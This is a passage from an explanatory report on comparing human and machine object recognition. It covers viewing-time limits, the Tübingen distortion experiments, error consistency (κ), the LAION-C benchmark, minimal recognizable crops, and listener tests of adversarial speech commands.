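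The 2,647 workers made 200,382 judgements of 4,771 images. Each image received 42 judgements, seven at each duration, and counted as recognized at a duration if at least four of the seven people were right. If all seven were guessing among the 50 categories, at least four would be right only about five times in a million. But seven is a small sample, so an image that only 40% of people could recognize at some duration would still pass the test 29% of the time. Averages over hundreds of images are therefore much more reliable than the minimum viewing time estimated for a single image.

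The researchers repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 12 people, 200 of the images and a fast monitor. At 10 seconds, the laboratory participants were nearly 100% accurate, about 10 percentage points better than the online workers, who were probably more distracted. At 17 ms, they were only about half as accurate as the online workers, whose slower screens had probably shown the picture for nearly twice as long as intended. An online baseline can therefore understate people's accuracy at long viewing times and overstate it at very short ones.

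ImageNet and ObjectNet are about equally hard for people, and both contain few hard images. Mayo and colleagues calculated that nearly 90% of benchmark performance comes from images that are easy for people. This matters for superhuman claims because a model can come close to the human average while doing badly on the rare images that take people longer to recognize.

The table compares four models on the images that people recognized fastest and slowest. ViT-L/16 and SWSL are large networks from around 2020, and CLIP learned from photographs paired with text.

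| Accuracy by minimum viewing time | ImageNet, 17 ms | ImageNet, 10 s | ObjectNet, 17 ms | ObjectNet, 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.4% | 64.7% | 80.3% | 27.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 98.8% | 80.7% | 96.6% | 44.9% |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 96.9% | 85.5% | 94.0% | 57.4% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14, 336 px) | 98.1% | 73.9% | 96.6% | 70.1% |

On the easiest images, ViT-L/16 did almost as well on ObjectNet as on ImageNet, but on the hardest it did 36 points worse on ObjectNet. People did essentially as well on one set as on the other, and in the laboratory they were almost perfect even on the hardest images. The grouping makes people look a little better than they are, since an image has a minimum viewing time only if most people recognized it at some point.

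CLIP's gap on the hardest images was only 4 points. The researchers did not know why it behaved more like people. One possible reason is that they gave every model except CLIP extra training on ImageNet pictures of the 50 categories, which would help those models more on ImageNet than on ObjectNet.

### What a brief display can establish

The argument for limiting viewing time is that a network that makes one pass over an image cannot look again. Comparing it with a person who can look for 10 seconds therefore mixes the quality of the first pass with the benefit of later ones. A short, masked display is a sensible way to separate the two, and it supports a claim such as "this network recognizes objects as accurately as people do at a glance".

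Equal accuracy would not show that the network recognizes images the way people do at a glance. Ollikka and colleagues found that networks and people who saw each image for 40 ms had similar error rates on rotated objects but failed on different pictures. For example, the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, which most people did not, while a jellyfish that looked like a lampshade misled only the people.

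Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) tested this more directly in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*. If later stages of human vision caused the difference in errors, people's errors should become more like a network's when those stages have less time to act. The researchers showed people pictures for between 8.3 and 267 ms, followed by a mask, and gave them 800 ms to choose among eight categories. They then measured error consistency, the extent to which two observers fail on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone predict. Between people and ten networks, it never rose above 0.4 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, about the level that earlier studies had found with longer displays. Many of the pictures were blurred or noisy, so the result may not apply to clear photographs. Still, it weakens the idea that a short display isolates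 a part of human vision that networks reproduce.

The argument against limiting viewing time is that it understates what people can do. The models in the table did worst on the images that people need to view longest, so a short display removes people's advantage where it is largest. Ollikka and colleagues raise this objection to experiments at Tübingen that showed images for 200 ms and suggested that networks were catching up with people on distorted images. A claim that a system recognizes objects better than people can requires a baseline in which people have enough time to recognize them. A time limit belongs in the baseline when the task itself has one, as when a driver glances at a road sign.

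Machines don't always outperform people who see an image only briefly. In *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children*, children as young as 3 identified pictures shown for 100 ms with masks before and after. Temple University (2025) reports that these preschoolers outperformed the best available vision models, except for some that had more visual experience than any human could have.

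### Equal budgets for people and models

A short viewing time is a different kind of limit from a network's single pass, so it doesn't put people and networks on an equal footing. A person who sees a picture for 63 ms then loses access to it, while a network has every pixel available throughout its computation. Mayo and colleagues point out that ordinary networks have no direct equivalent of viewing time, and they doubt that counting a recurrent network's repeated steps would provide one.

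Models can also trade accuracy for speed. One network in the same study, MSDNet, can give an answer at five points as an image passes through it. Its accuracy on the ImageNet pictures was 62.8% at the first point, 74.6% at the second and 81.0% at the last. On ObjectNet, it rose from 29.3% to 52.8%. Anyone who compares this network with people has to choose a stopping point for both, and either choice can change which scores higher.

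Newer models make the problem larger because many can write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can let them reason for longer or take a vote among many attempts. Ollikka and colleagues left their language models little room for this by asking for answers of one or two words. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, still got 97.7% of the rotated objects right. That is well above people at 150 ms and about one picture short of people with no time limit, so calling the model "better than people" would be true at 150 ms but unsupported when people have unlimited time.

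Recent experiments have not settled what an equal budget for people and models would be. Klein and colleagues, for example, varied the time people had and compared them with networks whose computation stayed the same. Researchers could give both sides the same number of seconds, but a faster chip would then raise a model's score without changing the model. They could instead spend the same amount on wages as on computing, which would help someone deciding whether to use people or a model, but the result would change with prices.

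For a claim about ability, it is better to test both people and the model at several time limits, up to the point where more time stops helping. If the model's quickest answers are more accurate than people's unhurried ones, the model is ahead whatever the time limit. If it beats only people who had 150 ms, the result shows only that it is more accurate than people at a glance. If it needs ten minutes of computing to beat someone who took 2 seconds, it is more accurate but much slower, and the claim should give both times. The same applies to longer work, such as software tasks that take professionals hours.

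## Recognising distorted images in the laboratory

Many of the experiments with 200 ms displays come from a group of vision scientists in Tübingen, Germany. Since 2017 they have distorted photographs and measured how well people and models can name the object. In 2018 people were far ahead, but by 2025 the best models scored higher than the best student on four of six distortions. Better models explain much of this change. But the researchers also had to invent new distortions, because the web pictures used to train models probably included the old ones.

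### People far ahead in 2018

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) altered ImageNet photographs in twelve ways, including adding random noise to every pixel, blurring the picture, removing everything except fine detail, lowering the contrast, rotating the picture and scrambling its local structure. Most distortions came in seven or eight strengths, from none to so strong that hardly anybody could recognise the object.

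Five or six people took part in each experiment (three in the one on colour), and together they completed 82,880 trials. They saw each picture for 200 ms, followed by a mask, and then picked one of 16 everyday categories. The researchers compared them with VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, the network that annotator A1 had narrowly beaten. All three networks were trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. To get an answer in 16 categories, the researchers added up the probabilities a network gave to all the ImageNet classes in each category, such as every breed of dog.

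When only the colours changed, people and networks did about equally well. People were slightly better at low contrast, and much better with noise, blur and rotation. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every image "bottle", while people spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories.

An average over several strengths of distortion depends on which strengths the researchers chose. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), an early report on some of these experiments, largely avoids this problem by estimating how strong a distortion had to be for accuracy to fall to 50%, using a straight line between the two nearest measured points. People tolerated clearly stronger noise than any of the report's three networks before their accuracy fell to 50%.

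In the 2018 study, the researchers also trained new networks from scratch on distorted pictures, one network for each distortion. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. Someone could therefore have claimed superhuman recognition of noisy pictures in 2018 by training a network on the same type of noise used in the test.

But this skill did not carry over to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to guessing on uniform noise, which makes each pixel a little lighter or darker, even though the two look much alike to a person. Training on more distortions hardly helped. Networks trained on eight kinds of picture, with one of the two kinds of noise left out, got only 11% to 14% right on the missing kind, compared with 6.25% for guessing and more than 70% for a network trained on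 that noise.

### What is new to a person and what is new to a model

Test data are out-of-distribution if they come from a different distribution than the training data. Researchers can check this for a network trained only on ImageNet, because they have the training pictures. Blur and heavy noise are rare in those pictures, so the 2018 test measured how well the networks handled unfamiliar distortions.

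Nobody has a list of the pictures a person has seen, but Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that people had certainly never seen many of the exact distortions in the experiment. They gave the example of a carnival parade, where someone who has never seen a shower of confetti still recognizes the objects behind it. The comparison is fair for the stranger distortions, such as scrambling the phases of a picture's spatial frequencies, but less convincing for blur, which is familiar to anyone who has taken off their glasses or driven in fog.

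So the 2018 comparison was partly between people with a lifetime of imperfect views and networks that had seen mostly clear photographs. It is good evidence that networks trained that way were far less robust than people, but it could not show how a network would do after seeing as many kinds of distorted image as a person has. Such networks existed within three years.

### Seventeen datasets in 2021

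For their 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues collected new human answers for the twelve distortions. The earlier experiments had shown different pictures to different people, which was enough to measure accuracy but not to check whether two people failed on the same picture. This time, everyone in an experiment saw the same pictures.

The researchers also used five other sets:

- sketches
- photographs reduced to their edges
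- black silhouettes
- photographs repainted in the style of a painting
- "cue conflict" pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin

The 17 datasets together have 90 observers and 85,120 trials, but each of the twelve distortion datasets had only four observers, and the other five had between five and ten each. The total of 90 is the sum of these groups, so it may count some people more than once. Four people is a small sample if people differ much in how well they recognise distorted images.

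Before the experiment, each observer had to name all 16 categories and do 320 practice trials on undistorted pictures, with a beep after every mistake. During the experiment, they saw their score after each block of 80 pictures. They earned €10 an hour or course credit, plus a bonus of up to €15 that grew with their accuracy.

The 52 models included 24 standard networks trained on ImageNet and others that differed in design, training method or amount of training data. More data made the biggest difference. ResNet-50, trained on about a million images, averaged 55.9% across the 17 datasets. ViT-L, trained on 14 million, averaged 73.3%, above the human average. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million, reached 82.9% and beat people by a wide margin.

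Some networks had been trained on adversarial examples, small patterns designed to mislead them, which is a popular way of making networks more robust. The more strongly a network had been trained this way, the worse it coped with ordinary distortions. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees could cut its accuracy by 50%.

The best models beat people on 12 of the 17 datasets. People were still ahead on sketches, edges, silhouettes, cue-conflict pictures and blur. This pattern has at least two possible explanations, which the experiment can't separate. People see drawings, shadows and blurred views in daily life, so these pictures may be more familiar to them than random noise. All five also preserve an object's overall shape while removing or changing its texture, and people rely on shape much more than most networks do.

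Cue-conflict pictures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, have no obviously right answer, so the comparison also depends on the scoring. If the reference label comes from the picture that supplied the shape, the human preference for shape counts as accuracy and the networks' preference for texture counts as error.

The averages exclude the easiest version of each distortion, because it was hardly distorted, and every version on which people averaged below 20%. This makes sense for studying whether models resemble people, but it slightly disadvantages models when testing a superhuman claim, because it ignores their correct answers on images that people can't make out.

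### Why "feedforward" matters

Geirhos and colleagues wrote that the best models exceed "human feedforward performance" on most of the datasets. "Feedforward" refers to the 200 ms display and the mask, which they used to limit people to roughly one pass over the picture. They acknowledged that people might do better with more time but did not test this.

Results for the undistorted pictures give some idea of how much the short display lowers accuracy. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the human answers from 2021. Their fitted average for undistorted pictures, some of them in greyscale, corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. That is low for telling dogs from chairs and airplanes. Even the least accurate of the five trained ImageNet labellers, who had no time limit, got 97.0% of the objects right. Faulty labels or careless clicks may explain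 some of the errors, but the short display probably caused many of them.

People would therefore probably have scored higher without the time limit, at least on images where the distortion left enough of the picture to study. Their higher scores might have erased ViT-L's narrow lead. Noisy Student's lead was larger, and nobody knows how much of it would have remained.

The time limit can't explain why the result changed between 2018 and 2021, because people saw the pictures for 200 ms in both studies. Models had improved a great deal against the same kind of human baseline. That improvement is more certain than the claim that models had overtaken people, which depends on how long people are allowed to look at the pictures.

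### Measuring whether two observers fail on the same pictures

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed error consistency, the measure that Klein and colleagues later used with brief displays. Its calculation starts with the share of pictures that two observers both get right or both get wrong, even if their wrong answers differ.

Accurate observers agree on most pictures even if their mistakes have nothing in common. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are independent, the expected agreement is

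p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond this level as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two observers each get 95% of 1,000 pictures right. By chance, they would both be right on 902.5 pictures and both wrong on 2.5, so the expected agreement is 90.5%. If they actually agree on 92%, κ is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. Despite the high agreement, 40 of each observer's 50 mistakes are on pictures that the other got right.

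A κ of 1 means the two fail on exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance. Negative values mean less overlap than chance, but κ can't fall far below zero for accurate observers. In this example, two observers with no mistakes in common would still agree on 90% of the pictures, which gives a κ of only −0.05.

The upper limit of κ can also be well below 1. If one observer is right 95% of the time and the other 75%, they must disagree on at least 20% of the pictures, so κ can't exceed 0.27. A low κ between a strong observer and a weak one may therefore come partly from the difference in accuracy.

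Measuring error consistency also requires many pictures. With 160, as in the experiments on edges and silhouettes, two unrelated observers of middling accuracy could get a κ between about −0.15 and 0.15 by chance. With the 1,280 cue-conflict pictures, that range shrinks to between about −0.05 and 0.05.

A high value would not prove that two observers work in the same way, because shared mistakes are necessary but not sufficient for a shared method. Geirhos and colleagues compare this with two sorting programs that use different methods but always produce the same list.

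### Models and people failed on different pictures

On the cue-conflict pictures, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a recurrent network designed to resemble the primate visual system. Its κ was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, so adding recurrent processing did not by itself make a network's mistakes more like a person's. The cue-conflict pictures deliberately set shape against texture, which leads people and networks to different answers, but consistency between people and networks was also close to zero for line drawings.

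The 2021 study extended the comparison to 17 datasets. The table shows six of its models, with averages over all the datasets.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Agreement with people | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 76.4% | 0.169 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 74.4% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 75.8% | 0.281 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 69.8% | 75.2% | 0.237 |
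| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9% | 66.5% | 0.208 |
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43.4% | 59.7% | 0.165 |

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people reach about 0.39 on this benchmark. CLIP came closest of the 52 models but was still well short.

Noisy Student, the most accurate model, agreed with people on more pictures than any other model did, but almost all of that agreement came from its high accuracy. Its error consistency was about the same as that of AlexNet, from 2012, so its pattern of mistakes was among the least human-like of the models.

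People and Noisy Student disagreed on 23.6% of the pictures. If people averaged 72%, a little below ViT-L, then Noisy Student alone was right on about 17% of the pictures and a person alone on about 6%. The person would have corrected more than a third of the model's mistakes, even though the model was 11 points more accurate. Replacing the person with the model would lose those corrections.

On the 12 datasets where models outperformed people, the more robust models' mistakes were no more human-like than those of other models, but on the five where people did better, a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency almost perfectly. The upper limit on κ may explain part of this relationship, because it rises as a weaker model's accuracy approaches that of people. The limit alone wouldn't explain the results on sketches, though, where a few models trained on very large datasets made mistakes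 more like people's than like those of standard networks.

### Why blur and noise stopped being new

By 2021 Geirhos and colleagues doubted that their distortions were new to every model. They thought that CLIP had probably not been trained on the strangest ones, but that its 400 million training images from the web must have included many in greyscale or low contrast. If so, some models had been trained on some of the test's distortions, and the 2018 study had shown how much such training can help.

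ImageNet-C, the usual test of robustness, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults to ImageNet photographs. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge public collection of web pictures used to train many models, for the names of these distortions and related ideas. They easily found grainy, blurred, snowy and badly compressed pictures like those in the test. A high score on ImageNet-C could therefore mean that a model handles unfamiliar images well, or just that its training data included similar pictures.

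The researchers then built six distortions that they thought unlikely to occur on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each small tile of the picture with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts bands of the picture sideways and separates its colours.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, slightly bent vertical strokes.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and similar figures.
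- **Stickers** covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes the cells of a 14-by-14 grid alternately much lighter and much darker.

Each distortion has five strengths. The researchers applied the distortions to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, after removing by hand any photograph that fitted more than one category. This avoids most of the problems with ImageNet's labels.

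They found that models do worse on these pictures than on ImageNet-C. This is weak evidence that the pictures are newer to models, since a picture can be hard without being new. They also used a standard measure of the distance between two collections of pictures, which put these at about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. This is better evidence, though it depends on how one particular network represents similarity.

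These distortions can probably be described only as "newer". The glitch effect follows a public program for making such pictures, so some are presumably online. Several of the strongest models were trained to fill in hidden parts of photographs, which is good preparation for recognising an object covered with stickers.

### Nineteen students against the best models

For the human baseline, Li and colleagues recruited 20 university students with normal or corrected eyesight and left out one who reported extreme tiredness. The other 19 judged 600 pictures each, making 11,400 judgements in all. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, long enough to look at several parts of it, and then had 2 seconds to click on a category. The longer viewing time answers much of the objection to the 200 ms displays, although it was still limited.

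The students practised on 90 pictures, half undistorted and half with distortions not used in the test, so that nobody began the test already used to its distortions. Each student was then apparently tested on 300 pictures with one distortion and 300 with another. Unlike the models, the students could get used to a distortion as they went along.

The students earned €12 an hour and could win 50 cents for each block of pictures in which they reached a threshold. The researchers describe this threshold as 90% accuracy, set from earlier results. Taken literally, that would have been nearly impossible, since the best student averaged 78.7% on the easiest distortion. The bonus would then have given students little reason to try harder.

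The table compares the students with the best model for each distortion and with one fixed model, EVA-02. The scores average all five strengths.

| | Average student | Best student | EVA-02 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 93.6% | 98.6% |
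| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 76.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 40.6% | 53.4% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 66.8% | 67.5% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. The best student and the best model were close on the first three distortions, but the model was far ahead on the other three. The multimodal language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 54.1% and 50.2%, above the average student but below the best one.

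### Does the claim hold up?

The study covers 58 models and 19 students, so taking the best of each group favours the models. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the detailed scores cover only 18 of the models. Luck also has little effect on those scores, since a typical model's score for one distortion is based on 21,840 pictures. The top model therefore really was better than the rest on pictures like these.

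However, the best model varies by distortion, and nobody can run three models and keep whichever turns out to be right. It is fairer to compare the students with a single model. EVA-02 beat the average student on all six distortions and the best student on four, so the result doesn't depend on switching between models.

The human baseline is weaker than "the best of 19" suggests. If each student did two distortions, only about six people attempted each one, and the 55.2% in the bottom row combines the best scores of several people. If all 19 had attempted every distortion and their abilities were normally distributed, the best score would be about one and a half times as far above the average as the best of six. That would raise the figure to roughly 59%, still below EVA-02's 66.8%.

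Each student's score is also based on only 300 pictures and could be off by about 5 points in either direction. The best student and the best model differ by less than that on mosaic, vertical lines and glitched pictures, so "matched" is the right word for those three.

An average over five distortion strengths can hide changes in who performs best. EVA-02 beat the best student on vertical lines overall, but people outperformed every model at the greatest strength.

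The models may also have answered correctly without recognising the objects. At the greatest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object and geometric shapes about 93%, and even the mildest versions hide more than 60%. Li and colleagues think the models very probably used what was left of the background. A patch of blue water may be enough to answer "fish", but a model that relies on it would fail on a fish lying on a kitchen table. Guessing from the surroundings is legitimate, and the students saw the same pixels and could have tried it too, but the score then doesn't show that a model can recognise hidden objects.

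The researchers did not test this explanation. They could have erased the object completely and checked how often models still named it, or moved objects to unusual backgrounds. Until someone runs such tests, the large leads on stickers and geometric shapes support only a claim about naming the category of a mostly covered photograph.

Background doesn't explain the results with the luminance checkerboard, which leaves the object uncovered. Li and colleagues suggest that some networks can adjust to light and dark regions separately. The equipment may also matter, because a network receives the exact value of every pixel, however dark the cell, while a person has to see differences in brightness on a screen.

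The models also performed unevenly. BEiT-v2-L, which was trained by filling in hidden parts of pictures, scored 43.8% on stickers, above the best student. On geometric shapes it scored 11.8%, not far above guessing, while the average student got 34.3%. GPT-4o tended to name what the stickers showed and miss the picture underneath. It mistook a mosaic of a fruit for a butterfly because many of the tiles contained butterflies.

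Neither the students nor the ordinary models had trained on the six distortions. When the researchers trained one network on about 336,000 distorted pictures, its score rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaic and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. The pictures therefore contain far more usable information than the students or the ordinary models used. Nobody has tested how much of it people could learn to use.

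A single network named the category of these distorted photographs more accurately than the average student with 2.5 seconds to look and no training on the distortions. The results solidly support this claim, but it is narrower than "superhuman vision".

### Grading distortions by how hard they are for people

Researchers can't tell how far a picture is from a person's training data without a list of what that person has seen. Xu and colleagues therefore propose measuring a distortion by how much it lowers human accuracy. This also lets researchers compare the severity of distortions that have no common scale, such as a blur setting of 5 and a noise setting of 0.2.

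They first convert each person's accuracy a to its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out scores near 100%. The score for a distortion is then

(average logit on distorted pictures − average logit on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation on undistorted pictures

On undistorted pictures, the average logit is 2.14 and the standard deviation is 0.28. If everyone got 75% of the distorted pictures right, the average logit would be 1.10 and the score would be −3.7. The score would be −7.6 at 50% accuracy and −17.3 at the guessing rate of 6.25%.

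Xu and colleagues applied this to 14 of the 17 datasets from 2021. They used a statistical procedure to sort the types and strengths of distortion into four groups, from about as easy as undistorted pictures to so hard that people were guessing. Sketches and pictures turned by 90 degrees were not reliably harder for people than ordinary photographs. With four to seven observers for each, the study could easily have missed a small effect. But the result illustrates how a picture can be far from a network's training data and still cause people hardly any trouble.

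Grading the pictures by difficulty shows differences that an overall average hides. Models were typically more accurate than people on the easiest pictures, but people often beat the models under heavy blur. Difficulty also changed which models made the most human-like mistakes. Convolutional networks, the older design, resembled people more than vision transformers did on moderately hard pictures, and less on very hard ones. Models trained on pictures together with text did well on both. At either level, none of the 31 models came close to being as consistent with people as two people were with each other.

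Xu and colleagues also warn against calculating error consistency for easy and hard pictures together. Suppose two observers are each right on 90% of mildly distorted pictures and 20% of strongly distorted ones, and their mistakes at each strength are unrelated. Within each strength, κ is 0. If researchers combine equal numbers of mildly and strongly distorted pictures, κ rises to 0.49, only because both observers do worse on the harder pictures.

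This could affect the LAION-C study, where consistency between models and people reached about 0.45. The description of the method suggests that the researchers calculated consistency once over all the human answers. If so, the real consistency was even lower, which would fit their view that models and people fail differently. But only one student saw each picture, so we don't know how consistent two students would have been with each other.

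The new scale measures how difficult a picture is, which is a poor guide to how unfamiliar it is. People find a street at night hard to see even though they know such scenes well, and they easily recognise a photograph in false colours even though it looks strange. The scale also depends on the conditions of the 2021 experiments, in which usually four people saw each picture for 200 ms. With 2.5 seconds to look, people would probably have found some of the "very hard" pictures only moderately hard, and researchers would have compared models with people on those pictures at a different difficulty level.

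## Experiments in which changing the task changed the verdict

A test score shows what somebody did on one occasion, which isn't always what they are able to do. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains this with a distinction from linguistics between performance, which is an observer's behaviour in a test, and competence, which is the knowledge or ability behind it. Native English speakers who say "I swimmed yesterday" have made a performance error, because they know the past tense of "swim". If they can't follow a conversation in Mandarin, it's because they lack competence in the language.

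Psychologists who study infants and animals rely on this distinction. Babies seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, since they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface. They may drop their toys only because they can't control their hands well, not because they know nothing about gravity. A better test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, but that may be only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

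Human baselines measure performance, so obstacles such as A1's and A2's unfamiliarity with ImageNet's list of categories can lower them. Firestone describes three ways to keep such obstacles from determining the result of a comparison. Researchers can give the machine a human limitation, as Elsayed and colleagues did when they blurred the networks' input images much as the eye does. They can give people a machine's limitation, such as having to choose from a fixed list of answers. Or they can give each side a version of the task that suits it.

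### How the choice of crops created a difference

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, studied how little of a picture people need to recognise what it shows. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Less than Meets the Eye*, they recruited thousands of people on Mechanical Turk. They cropped each picture slightly or lowered its resolution, asked people to name the object, and repeated this with the reduced version for as long as at least half of the people succeeded. They ended with a minimal crop, which most people could recognise but would fail to recognise if it were reduced any further.

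People's recognition fell sharply at that last cut. The "recognition gap" measures this drop. If 90% of people recognise the minimal crop and 20% recognise the next smaller one, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision programs tested on the same crops. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that are critical for recognition and that current models lack.

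But the researchers had found these crops by looking for where people start to fail, and a machine that relies on other details would start to fail somewhere else. Suppose a high jumper clears 1.80 metres but not 1.82. A jumper whose limit is 2 metres clears both heights, and one whose limit is 1.60 clears neither, so neither of them shows a drop between 1.80 and 1.82.

The averaging also guaranteed a large gap for people. Ullman's team told Funke and colleagues that it had averaged only over pairs in which more than 65% of people recognised the minimal crop and fewer than 20% recognised the smaller version. Every such pair therefore had a human gap of at least 0.45, but the rule set no minimum gap for the machines.

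Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a machine as the observer. They used BagNet-33, a network that can classify images as small as 33 pixels across, and followed these steps:

1. Find the probability that the network gives to the correct category for the whole picture.
2. If it is at least 50%, make several versions that are 20% smaller or have 20% lower resolution.
3. Keep the version with the highest probability and cut it again in the same way.
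4. Stop when the probability for every smaller version is below 50%.

They then subtracted the probability for the best of the smaller versions from the probability for the minimal crop. Ullman and colleagues had used the worst of the smaller versions, which gives a larger gap. Even with the stricter definition, BagNet-33's average gap on Ullman's pictures was 0.99. For a picture of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step. The network also had a large gap on pictures from ImageNet.

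The search guarantees that the probability crosses 50%, but if a network's probability declined gradually, it might fall only from 52% to 47%, a gap of 0.05. The search alone therefore doesn't explain this network's sudden collapse. People and the network need different details to recognize an object, but both can suddenly stop recognizing it when the picture shrinks a little.

An earlier study used crops chosen for a network and found the opposite of Ullman's result. The network's recognition dropped fairly sharply and people's dropped only a little. By Ullman's reasoning, this would mean that people, not the network, lack something critical for recognition, which is hard to believe because people recognise objects so well.

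The figure of 0.99 rests on only three pictures, because one of the ten originals had no suitable ImageNet category and BagNet-33 gave the correct category a probability of at least 50% on only three of the other nine. The ImageNet test is better evidence, since about 600 of its 1,000 pictures met that threshold. The two gaps also measure different things, since the human gap is a change in the share of observers who are right and BagNet-33's is a change in one network's confidence. Networks like this tend to be overconfident, giving a category almost all of the probability or almost none. Testing many different networks and counting how many are right about each crop would match the human measure more closely. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that machines have no recognition gap, but it can't show that their gap is larger than people's.

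### Five checks for a comparison

Funke and colleagues recommend five checks for anyone who compares human and machine vision:

1. **Isolate the property of interest.** People and networks differ in many ways at once, so a difference in their results could have several causes.
2. **Align the conditions.** Viewing time, instructions, experience and the choice of pictures should be as close as possible, and researchers should state any differences that remain.
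3. **Separate necessary from sufficient mechanisms.** A method that solves a task may not be the only one that does.
4. **Test whether the result generalises.** It may not hold for other pictures or tasks.
5. **Resist human bias.** People tend to assume that a machine that solves a task solves it as they would.

The researchers' own test with closed outlines shows why a high score needs these checks. People were right 88.39% of the time, while a ResNet-50 trained by the researchers on 14,000 such drawings was right 99.95% of the time. Someone could have reported that result as superhuman.

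People saw each drawing for only a tenth of a second and had only 48 practice trials, which put them at a disadvantage to the network. But they chose between two drawings, which is usually easier than judging one at a time, as the network did.

The researchers then changed the drawings without retraining the network. It still did well when the outlines were curved or had more edges, but its accuracy was close to chance when the lines had a different thickness or colour. Adjusting its decision threshold for each new set of drawings did not solve the problem. People, by contrast, were right 90.52% of the time when the lines were white instead of black. The network was more accurate than people only on drawings much like those it had trained on.

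A BagNet-33 trained on the same task scored close to 90%, although it can only use patches 33 pixels wide, which are usually too small to show whether an outline closes. The researchers had expected the task to require following the whole outline, but the network mostly relied on short lines with a loose end, which they had accidentally drawn only in the open outlines.

An AI's ability is no less real if it works differently from a person's. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call the opposite view "mechanistic chauvinism" and argue that a method should be judged by whether it works in new cases. By that standard, the ResNet-50's skill was narrow because it failed when the lines changed, whatever method it used.

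Funke and colleagues reasonably expected people to do well on all 15 of their variations, but reported human scores only for black and white lines. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against comparing machines with an inflated idea of human competence, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". If a machine's failure on a new version of a task counts against it, researchers should test people on that version too.

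### A difference that seemed to survive a fair test

Firestone illustrates a deep difference between people and machines with the task of deciding whether two abstract shapes are the same. An earlier team had trained nine networks on problems like this, and all of them did little better than guessing. On one problem, people needed about six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Firestone found no superficial obstacle. People and networks had the same two possible answers, the pictures were simple, and even ducklings can learn similar tasks.

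Those networks had at most six layers. Funke and colleagues tried a much deeper one, a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, and gave it 28,000 examples of each problem. Its accuracy was above 90% on every problem in the original set, including those about sameness. Firestone had wisely limited his conclusion to the kinds of network tested, since testing a few small networks can't establish what networks in general are unable to do.

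With only 1,000 examples, the ResNet-50 still did worse on sameness than on problems about position. People come to the experiment with a lifetime of seeing things that match and things that don't, so this doesn't show that they learn such rules more efficiently. Six examples for an adult and a million for a new network don't measure the same kind of learning.

### Speech that people supposedly couldn't hear

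In 2016, security researchers made audio commands that a speech-recognition program recognized but people reportedly heard as noise. They took computer-generated speech and removed the features that the program didn't use. They then asked people to write down what the clips said, and reported that none of the listeners had understood the commands or even believed they were hearing speech.

In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) point out that transcription is a very demanding test. A listener who catches only "9-1-1" in a garbled request to dial that number can't transcribe the sentence, but knows what the phone is about to do. They made new clips by the same method and gave people two answers to choose from, so guessing would score 50%. They recruited 100 people online for each of five experiments and excluded those who failed attention or sound checks.

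| What listeners had to do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pick the speech from two clips, one of them the other played backwards | 70.6% |
| Say whether a single clip was speech | 62.2% |
| Pick the next word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| Pick the next word, with the options hidden until the clip had finished | 67.8% |
| Pick the answer to a spoken sum, such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

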